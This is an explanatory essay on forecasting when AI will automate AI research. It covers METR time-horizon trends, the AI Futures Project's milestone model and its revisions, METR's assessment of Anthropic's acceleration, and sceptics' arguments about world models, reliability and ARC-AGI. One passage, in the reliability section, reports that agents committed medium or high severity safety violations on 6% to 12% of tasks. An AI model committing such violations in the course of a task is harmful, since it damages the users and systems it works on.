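The same problem arose with Mythos. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the trend in Anthropic's public models alone could look like a single step up at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. (RSI, recursive self-improvement, means AI speeding up the development of its own successors.) The line is steeper when the company's unreleased models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well.

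These readings lead to different forecasts. A one-off jump that doubles the horizon brings every later milestone forward by one doubling time, about four months at the 131-day rate. A slope 1.63 times as steep shortens the wait for every later milestone by 39%, which is about six months for a milestone 15 months away and almost two years for one five years away. Mistaking a jump for a steeper slope therefore causes a forecasting error that is small for next year but grows large by the 2030s.

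AGI is harder to place on the trend. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system able to do everything human experts can, at a given success rate, would have an infinite time horizon at that rate, since no task would be too long for it. A horizon that doubles at fixed intervals never becomes infinite. The trend can give a date for a one-month or one-year horizon, but AGI in this sense would require the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point. METR fitted a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a definite date, to the horizons of models released up to March 2025, but an exponential fitted much better. Growth could still become faster than exponential later, but extending the exponential wouldn't tell a forecaster when that would begin.

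## Models that forecast one milestone after another

An extrapolated trend shows how fast AI has improved but not why, so forecasters can't use it to predict when the pace will change. AI that does AI research could change the pace, since each better system would speed up work on the next. Some forecasters build this feedback into a model in which reaching one milestone brings the next one closer. The best-known model of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which an AI company automates its own research and develops superintelligence soon afterwards.

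### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has five main milestones:

| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace all of an AI company's human programmers, using 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Also match a research staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best researcher |
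| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Lead the best researcher by twice as much as the best leads the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Lead the best people by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The December 2025 version estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extending METR's time horizon trend to a level that the forecasters think would be enough to replace programmers. It then adjusts for slower growth in computing power and staff, for help from AI itself, and for the possibility that the horizon grows faster than exponentially. The right level is largely a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100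 years.

Getting from an automated coder to a SAR requires research taste, the ability to choose research directions, pick good experiments and learn from the results. The model multiplies it by the number of experiments the company can run in a given time:

$$R = \text{research taste} \times \text{experiment throughput}.$$

$R$ is the research effort. Automated coding raises throughput, but only up to a point, because experiments also need computing power. AI raises the average taste by replacing the researchers it is better than. This helps little while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and much more once everyone relies on its judgement.

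Research effort improves software efficiency, $S$, which is how much capability the company gets from a given amount of computing power:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta}R, \qquad \text{so the growth rate of } S \text{ is } \frac{R}{S^{\beta}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. More efficient software, multiplied by the computing power used for training, gives more capable AI, whose better coding and taste increase $R$ again.

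With the model's median value, $\beta = 0.315$, doubling the research effort doubles the growth rate at first. By the time software is nine times as efficient, growth has returned to its original rate, because $9^{0.315} \approx 2$. A single increase in research effort therefore raises growth only temporarily. For progress to keep accelerating, AI must add to the research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

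The same equations apply throughout, so the milestones mark points on a continuous path. The forecasters took some of the parameters from data and guessed the rest. The TED-AI and ASI milestones depend on the step from research ability to general ability, which the forecasters describe as very rough.

### Whether each doubling comes sooner

Once AI does all the research, a simple version of the model shows what would happen if only research taste kept improving. Suppose taste grows in proportion to $S^m$. The growth rate of $S$ is then proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$, and $S$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/m}$ for taste to double. Each doubling of taste therefore takes $b$ times as long as the one before, where

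$$b = 2^{\beta/m - 1}.$$

If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, $b$ is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last, which is the mathematical core of an "intelligence explosion". If $m$ is smaller than $\beta$, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows the size of this effect if the first doubling takes six months.

| $b$ | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17 months | 19 months |
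| 1.0 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 13 years |

The December 2025 median was $m = 0.248$, which gives a $b$ of 1.2 and no explosion from taste alone. But $b$ was below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. The full model also includes growth in computing power, which makes progress faster than in the table. Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow an automated coder within one year and a 60% chance within three.

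Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that full automation would first make software progress two to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of eight. It gives a probability of about 60% that progress would then accelerate further. Its central estimate of the returns to research, $r$, is 1.2, and values above 1 mean acceleration. The corresponding ratio in the AI Futures model, $m/\beta$, is 0.79, so that model's central case is deceleration. The groups measure research inputs differently, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but both groups consider acceleration and deceleration quite possible.

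### The 2025 version and its critics

The model that accompanied *AI 2027* had a different first milestone, the superhuman coder (SC). An SC has to be as productive as a company with 30 copies of each programmer, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. With median settings, one variant of the model gave an SC arrival date of January 2027 if the time horizon grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if it grew exponentially.

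Faster-than-exponential growth makes a forecast insensitive to what AI can currently do. Suppose the horizon's next doubling takes five months and each one after that takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of $5/(1-0.9) = 50$ months, so the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it is now a minute or a day. By August 2026 the forecasters themselves listed disagreement about the curve's shape as a serious weakness of the method, since it could lead to vastly different dates.

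The blogger titotal published a long critique of the model in 2025. Lifland checked it for factual errors and accepted some of its points but disagreed about method. titotal advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI, rather than plans that would fail badly if a forecast were wrong. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replies that the group never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. A commenter on a draft of the critique thought the model mainly formalised its builders' existing beliefs and so would not persuade anyone who started from different assumptions.

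The December 2025 revision supports the critics on how fragile the dates were. With median settings, the new version put the SC in December 2031, almost five years later than the January 2027 result. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference roughly as follows:

- **Two years** came from less help from AI before the milestone. The old version had ignored the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so a doubled research effort doubled the growth rate for ever. It also had a bug that exaggerated early speed-ups.
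- **One year** came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- **One year** came from including the computing power that experiments need.
- **One year** came from new settings, mostly for the time horizon trend.

The forecasters said that these improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had. Still, the way Lifland used the old model gives some support to the group's reply. In April 2025 his own median for the SC was 2030, later than the model's, because he had allowed for undiscovered mistakes.

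### The revisions, milestone by milestone

The group has changed its milestones as well as its dates. The table gives each forecaster's median date, or the model's result with median settings.

| Forecast made | Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Model | SC | January 2027 or September 2028 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | SC | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | SC | 2030 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2031 |
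| July 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Model | SC | December 2031 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2032 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters | SAR | Likely during 2027 |

Lifland's forecast for the same milestone moved four years later. Comparing his 2035 date with the year in the title *AI 2027* gives eight years, which overstates the change. According to a summary in the Longterm Wiki, the group corrected press reports in January 2026 and said that it had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

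The meaning of SAR has changed. In April 2025 a SAR had to outdo the company's best researchers sped up 30-fold and copied 30 times, but since December 2025 it has only had to match them. Since August 2026, all the forecasts have also been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Some earlier forecasts were unclear about this.

The latest revision could lead readers to confuse two milestones. The AI Futures Project calls a SAR likely in 2027, but superintelligent AI (ASI) is three milestones further on. On 19 November 2026, *Defense One* ran *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) under a headline saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

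### Measuring programmers' speed-up instead

In August 2026 the group added a different way to date the automated coder, because nobody could say which time horizon an automated coder would need. The new method starts from coding uplift, $U$, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. If the excess over 1 doubles every $D$ months, the wait until a target $U^*$ is

$$D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}\right).$$

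Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. These give a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. Starting from a current uplift of 1.04, which he treated as a rough lower bound, would delay the date to spring 2030. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which he derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would bring it forward to November 2027.

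Two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on the time horizon, gave him almost the same date. He saw this as a reason for more confidence, but he had chosen the settings for all three himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be.

### How much of Anthropic's pace comes from AI

Three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 key employees. In the conclusions that thezvi quotes, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

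METR said with confidence that growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. The 80% figure is harder to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

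Employees report large productivity gains from AI, but the public evidence for these gains is weak. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The numbers came partly from informal Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and its framing, and because people generally struggle to judge how much AI helps them.

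Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, based his estimate on the amount of code rather than on self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this increase and standard economic assumptions, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The result assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

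More productive researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a fourfold speed-up of labour would mean. The company would be equally happy with no AI and employees who did four hours' work in every hour. They would still have to wait for experiments to run. If multiplying labour by $L$ multiplies the pace of progress by, say, $L^{0.4}$, then:

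| Labour speed-up | Speed-up of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 2.7 |

With this invented exponent, the self-reported 12-fold gain would mean faster progress than METR's central estimate for all causes combined. Either the employees exaggerated, the people who answered were not typical, or extra labour helps less than this exponent implies.

Anthropic had reported a smaller speed-up than METR. In its August risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, 2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below a factor of two and a statement that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the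 speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi.

A doubling matters because Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards once AI dramatically accelerates its progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, this means that overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already passed that threshold. The company told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

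The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so these data alone can't show whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1. The evidence that the acceleration is substantial is stronger than the evidence that it falls on either side of the line. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, took a similar view in a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreeing with many of METR's conclusions but saying it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions by saying the missing details could help competitors go faster.

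### The update of 10 November 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This is consistent with AI accounting for 80% of a twofold acceleration on a multiplicative scale, since AI would then contribute a factor of $2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$ and other causes $2^{0.2} \approx 1.15$. With METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 for the total acceleration, AI's factor would be 1.2 or 2.4.

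An acceleration of 1.7 was about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. It was also a failure for the group's model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the August version had put the probability of an acceleration of 1.7 or more in November below 4%.

After a surprise this large, a forecaster can doubt either the model or the measurement. Suppose METR would produce such a high estimate 80% of the time if the acceleration were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who started at 4% should then move only to

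$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.8}{0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.1} = 25\%.$$

Someone who started at 20%, because she didn't fully trust the model, should move to 67%. The forecasters had always said that they didn't fully trust it, so a large revision was reasonable. But they then treated the 1.7 as roughly correct in most of their new calculations, which gave these dates for a SAR:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
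| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reported speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability-index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
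| Keep only the AI Futures simulations that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date because simulations with such a high acceleration in November usually already have AI with good research taste, and they include further help from AI. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because most of the matching simulations had been speeding up even more sharply than that.

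The filtered forecast relies on the model's extreme cases, since fewer than one simulation in 25 reached 1.7 by November with Kokotajlo's settings. If Anthropic sped up because of something the model leaves out, those simulations reached 1.7 for the wrong reason, and their later dates are of little use as forecasts. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why their model had failed but came to no firm conclusion.

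The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on the same small set of data from Anthropic. After weighing all this, every forecaster in the group thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a strong update towards early automation of AI research but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Anthropic's results mostly strengthen the first link. They also count against economists who thought a shortage of computing power would prevent even a doubling of speed. But the shortage could still limit progress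 later, which Davidson had always considered more plausible. Some new algorithms may also show their advantage only in larger training runs, so AI researchers could not find them quickly without more computing power.

Naam rejects the forecasts for a different reason, the gap between benchmark results and real work. His criticism makes it risky to use progress on well-specified tasks to predict when a SAR will arrive, since a SAR would also have to choose good research questions. It has less bearing on whether Anthropic has sped up, because Anthropic has not released comparable data. Even well-informed outsiders had underestimated the speed-up; thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

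Outsiders can't settle the dispute without better access. Sarma and colleagues recommend that people independent of the AI companies and the forecasters test influential forecasting models, as climate scientists and economists test theirs. METR's assessment is a step in that direction, but it examined only one company.

### Adding up uncertain steps

All these models forecast a chain of steps, and a chain can take much longer than its parts suggest. Suppose the step to an automated coder and the step from there to a SAR are each equally likely to take half a year, one year or four years. The median for each step is one year, so it is tempting to expect both to take two. If the steps are independent, these nine totals are equally likely:

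| | Second step: 0.5 | Second step: 1 | Second step: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First step: 0.5** | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| **First step: 1** | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| **First step: 4** | 4.5 | 5 | 8 |

The median total is 4.5 years because five of the nine combinations contain at least one slow step, which is enough to make the whole chain slow. If the steps are fully correlated, so that a quick first step always means a quick second one, the only possible totals are 1, 2 and 8 years, and the median is 2. The average is about 3.7 years in both cases.

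Correlation makes both early and late finishes more likely. It raises the chance of finishing in one year from 11% to 33%, and the chance of needing eight years by the same amount.

The AI Futures model includes some correlation between when an SC arrives and how fast progress is afterwards. Later doublings shortened faster than in the original *AI 2027* model in 35% of the simulations that reached an SC in 2027, compared with about 17% of all simulations. This is partly because the forecasters deliberately linked the settings for coding and research taste, and partly because some settings strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the milestone.

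Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right. If the first step takes a long time, companies will meanwhile have built up huge amounts of computing power, which could make the next step very fast. In the extreme case, a first step of half a year is always followed by a second step of four years, and vice versa. The totals are then 4.5, 2 and 4.5 years, so the median is back at 4.5.

### The multiple-stage fallacy and its opposite

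Probabilities need the same care as durations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, used the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost any event look unlikely by listing many steps it requires, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them. He argued that people who do this forget to ask how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, hesitate to call any step nearly certain, and overlook other routes to the same result.

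Three conditions for a SAR in 2027 are that METR's estimate is roughly right, that no shortage of computing power or data stops further acceleration, and that AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace. If each has a 70% probability and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is $0.7^3 \approx 34\%$.

The three conditions probably aren't independent. If Anthropic's pace really has doubled, that is some evidence against an imminent shortage, and both together make continued improvement in taste more likely. With conditional probabilities of 70%, 85% and 90%, the chance that all three hold is 54%. If each has a 70% chance on its own and we don't know how they are related, the chance could be as high as 70%, if all three hold in exactly the same cases. It could be as low as 10% if their failures never overlap, because three separate 30% chances of failure add up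 to 90%.

A SAR could also arrive by other routes. If it did so in 20% of the cases where at least one condition fails, its probability would rise from 34% to $0.34 + 0.66 \times 0.2 = 47\%$.

So Yudkowsky is right about a real and common mistake, but multiplication isn't the mistake. The rule

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

is always correct, and a sceptic who uses the right conditional probabilities commits no fallacy however many steps she lists. Anyone who accuses her of one should say which probability is too low or which route she has missed. The accusation alone doesn't make the event likely.

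The opposite mistake is to forget that every added requirement makes a story less probable, an error psychologists have reproduced in experiments. Someone who finds all three conditions plausible may feel 80% sure that all of them will be met. But if each has a 70% chance, the chance of all three can't exceed 70%, however correlated they are. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each will all happen only 35% of the time. People are particularly likely to make this error with a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027*, because its details explain one another and so seem to support one another. Its exact sequence of events is very unlikely. The arrival of superintelligence by a given date is more probable, since many other sequences also lead to it.

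The same check applies to the November forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to a SAR arriving in 2027 and a 50% chance to TED-AI arriving before 2028. A TED-AI would almost certainly be able to do a SAR's work, so she must think that if a SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI has a $0.5/0.7 \approx 71\%$ chance of following before the year ends. Most of the simple methods put the SAR in the second half of 2027, which leaves only a few months. Her forecast for TED-AI therefore depends heavily on how fast progress is after full automation, the part of the model that Kokotajlo said in December 2025 he trusted least.

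The chain also needs the condition that nobody deliberately slows development. AI companies and governments have more reason to slow down as a SAR gets closer, and this correlation makes early dates less likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, while METR's assessment was under way. Suppose a SAR is technically within reach by the end of 2027 in 70% of cases, and a slowdown prevents it in 40% of those but happens in only 5% of the others. The overall chance of a slowdown is then 29.5%. A forecaster who treats slowdowns as independent of technical progress would put the chance of a SAR by that date at $0.7 \times 0.705 \approx 49\%$, but the correct figure is $0.7 \times 0.6 = 42\%$.

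## Arguments that an ability is missing or that use will lag

Trend lines and milestone models assume that AI companies can reach later milestones by continuing with roughly their current methods. Some sceptics reject this because they think present systems lack an ability that these methods can't supply. Others accept that the ability may come soon but expect the economy to take decades to use it.

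### From a missing ability to a late date

The argument from a missing ability usually goes like this:

1. Present systems lack some ability.
2. The next stage requires it.
3. More of the same training will not supply it.
4. So the next stage is far off, or nobody can date it.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these three premises alone. It also depends on how long researchers would need to supply the ability in some other way. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that AGI needs a new idea. If it doesn't, she gives AGI an 80% chance within six years. If it does, she thinks researchers have a 10% chance of finding the idea in any given year, and that AGI would follow two years later. The idea then has to arrive within four years, which has a probability of $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$, so her overall forecast is

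$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.34 \approx 48\%.$$

She mostly agrees with the sceptics about the missing idea, yet she gives AGI almost an even chance within six years.

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, also gave a fairly early estimate. Sarma and colleagues quote him as saying in October 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer.

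### LeCun on world models and planning

LeCun won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded AMI Labs. He argues that large language models (LLMs) lack a world model, an internal model that predicts the effects of actions. The idea is older than AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 1948 experiment in which rats that had learned a maze took shortcuts they had never walked, which suggests they had a mental map of it.

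If $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is an action, a world model is a function $f$ that predicts

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

A system can plan by applying $f$ repeatedly to different sequences of actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result. A kitchen robot could predict that pushing a plate will knock a glass off the table, and reach around the glass instead. LeCun's proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses observations into an abstract representation and makes predictions in that representation, so it can ignore details such as the exact pattern of light on the glass.

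One of his arguments against LLMs is that their mistakes accumulate. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-authored, write that these models' errors "diverge exponentially with prediction length". They cite a lecture slide of his with the formula $(1-e)^n$ for the chance that $n$ steps are all correct, where $e$ is the error rate per step. The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the result. If the system notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, the effective error rate is $e(1-r)$. With an error rate of 1%, this makes a large difference:

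| Share of mistakes repaired | Number of steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| 90% | 693 |
| 99% | 6,931 |

The chance of success falls exponentially with length in every row, as LeCun argues, but the formula sets no limit on how long a task can become before success is unlikely. A coding agent that runs its program and reads the error messages can fix many of its mistakes, which is probably one reason METR's time horizons have grown so much. LeCun's argument is stronger when mistakes can't be undone, such as when an agent deletes a database or a robot drops a glass.

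Researchers also disagree about whether LLMs lack world models. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that LeCun confuses a model's output with its internal representation. Its main example is OthelloGPT, a language model for the board game Othello. The model outputs moves, but researchers can read the state of the board from its internal activity. This shows that predicting symbols can produce a world model, but Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, so it doesn't show that an LLM has a good model of a real environment such as a kitchen.

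The evidence on planning is also mixed. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that LLaMA-33B, a fairly small model, generated better plans with a method called RAP than GPT-4 did with step-by-step reasoning. RAP uses the language model as an approximate world model and searches over possible actions. But the survey also finds that such models become substantially less accurate as they predict further ahead.

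LeCun's other main argument concerns data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese press report from 30 November 2026, describes an interview clip in which he compares a language model with a four-year-old. Training text of 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A child who has been awake for 16,000 hours, with two megabytes a second passing through the optic nerve, has received

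$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \text{ MB} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes}.$$

He concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI. The comparison shows that text is a small part of the available data, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a system can learn from data. What a person sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, and people blind from birth still learn to reason about the physical world. Developers can also train models on images and video, so even a sound argument against text-only training would not rule out the current approach as a whole.

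LeCun has not softened his position. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that LLMs do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that in July he accepted that they can write code and pass the bar exam but called them "completely useless" for signals such as industrial video. He pointed to the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves everywhere.

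LeCun's paper with Goldfeder and colleagues is more cautious than his speeches. They find the case for world models persuasive but say the best architecture for fast adaptation "remains an open research question". In a lecture described by Brown University (2026), LeCun called the idea that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His company had recently raised over $1 billion to pursue the alternative, so he has a financial interest in this claim, just as the companies that build LLMs have one in the opposite.

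### Marcus and Karpathy on reliability

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues that neural networks can't be reliable on their own. He wants developers to combine them with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. In March 2022 he published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall".

Marcus's prediction about scaling has a mixed record. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott pointed out that later GPT models had quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed. Marcus answered that the models had only seen more text and still lacked "cognitive models of the world". He may be right about the cause, but a list of failures is still weak evidence about how soon they will disappear. In a 2025 New York Times opinion piece, *How to Rethink A.I.*, he still held that more data helps "only to a degree".

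By November 2026 he was arguing that the companies had adopted his approach. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports an interview in which he says that they have surrounded their models with conventional programming since late 2023, and that nobody wants to admit it. Claude Code, for example, is the software around Anthropic's model. Its code, which Anthropic published by mistake in March 2026, had more than 500,000 lines. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

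That percentage doesn't measure how much of the agent's ability comes from rules. The old symbolic systems put an expert's knowledge into their rules, whereas Claude Code's software manages permissions, tools and memory, and the model supplies the knowledge. But if Marcus is right that this combination is what AI has been missing, companies have been adding it for three years. His argument then counts against relying on bigger models alone, but no longer supports a late date.

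Reliability is still a serious problem. *AI's Reliability Gap* describes a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues, who found that agents' reliability lags well behind their accuracy and in some respects doesn't improve at all in more advanced models. Minor changes in naming or data format could make an agent fail. GPT 5.5 committed safety violations of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%. If violations were independent, the chance of at least one in ten such tasks would be 46% for GPT 5.5 and 72% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since, so these rates may be out of date.

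Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, also emphasises reliability but is more optimistic about the technology. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, titled *AGI is still a decade away*, he expected agents to take about ten years to be able to work like an employee or intern. He said they couldn't yet learn continuously from what people told them and were poor at using computers. He thought these problems were difficult but solvable.

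His estimate draws on his experience at Tesla. He thinks going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and his team gained two or three such "nines" in about five years. At that pace, a decade would bring four to six. In October 2026, agents succeeded only 46% of the time on OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, so they hadn't reached the first nine, which is 90%.

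The comparison with cars may be too pessimistic for office work, because a person can check a draft before it does harm, and a company can use an agent that fails one time in ten if its work is quick to check. Karpathy also gave the interview before the wide adoption of coding agents, which Dominski and colleagues date to January 2026. The interview is therefore better evidence about the obstacles than about how fast developers have since reduced them.

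### The first-step fallacy

Karpathy's point about nines resembles a warning from the 1960s. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, complained that researchers who got a computer to show a little ability at a task thought only technical work remained. He considered the step from no ability to a little much smaller than the step from a little to doing the task well.

In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described what he called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that any improvement in an AI program is progress along a continuous path to human-like intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The monkey gets measurably closer, but it can't reach the moon by climbing.

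This is a fair objection to anyone who treats a rising score as proof that AGI lies ahead, but it doesn't show that a given method can't lead to AGI. In his best-known example, from 1960, Bar-Hillel argued that no existing or imaginable program could correctly interpret "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box. The reader has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel was right that the methods of his day would fail, as did those of the following decades. Yet current language models handle the sentence easily, although nobody wrote the sizes of boxes and pens into them as rules.

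### ARC-AGI as a test of the missing ability

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system learns a new kind of task from very little information, an ability that many sceptics thought LLMs lacked. They grew out of François Chollet's 2019 proposal to define intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In the first two versions, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments without instructions, so the system has to explore to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all of these environments.

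| Test | Date | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | About 1% to 3% | Leading models around the test's release |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | 95.0% | OpenAI's own table |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | Claude Opus 4.6, as revised in April |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.16% | Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features |

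The 95.0% comes from the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, because it tested them all with the same harness (the scaffolding between the model and the test). The 99.9% run used features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context during a long game. Both scores are from the same day, so the 37-point difference isn't progress over time.

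These results refute the claim that systems built around LLMs can't learn unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples or from exploration. They also show that the lack of an ability can be a poor guide to when it will arrive. A sceptic who cited the 0.50% score in March 2026 was right that the models lacked the ability, but six months later a model had most of it on the standard harness. The test is particularly relevant to LeCun's position because Goldfeder and colleagues also want to measure AI by how fast it learns new tasks, and call their definition "most similar to Chollet's".

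Sceptics can still point out that once a test is public, developers can train models on thousands of similar puzzles, which improves scores even if nobody has seen the hidden questions. Models had improved greatly at grid puzzles by the time ARC-AGI-3 replaced that format, but their scores then fell close to zero. This suggests that part of what they had learned was specific to those puzzles. ARC-AGI-3's environments are also simple and digital, so success in them doesn't show that a robot could work in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is LeCun's main concern.

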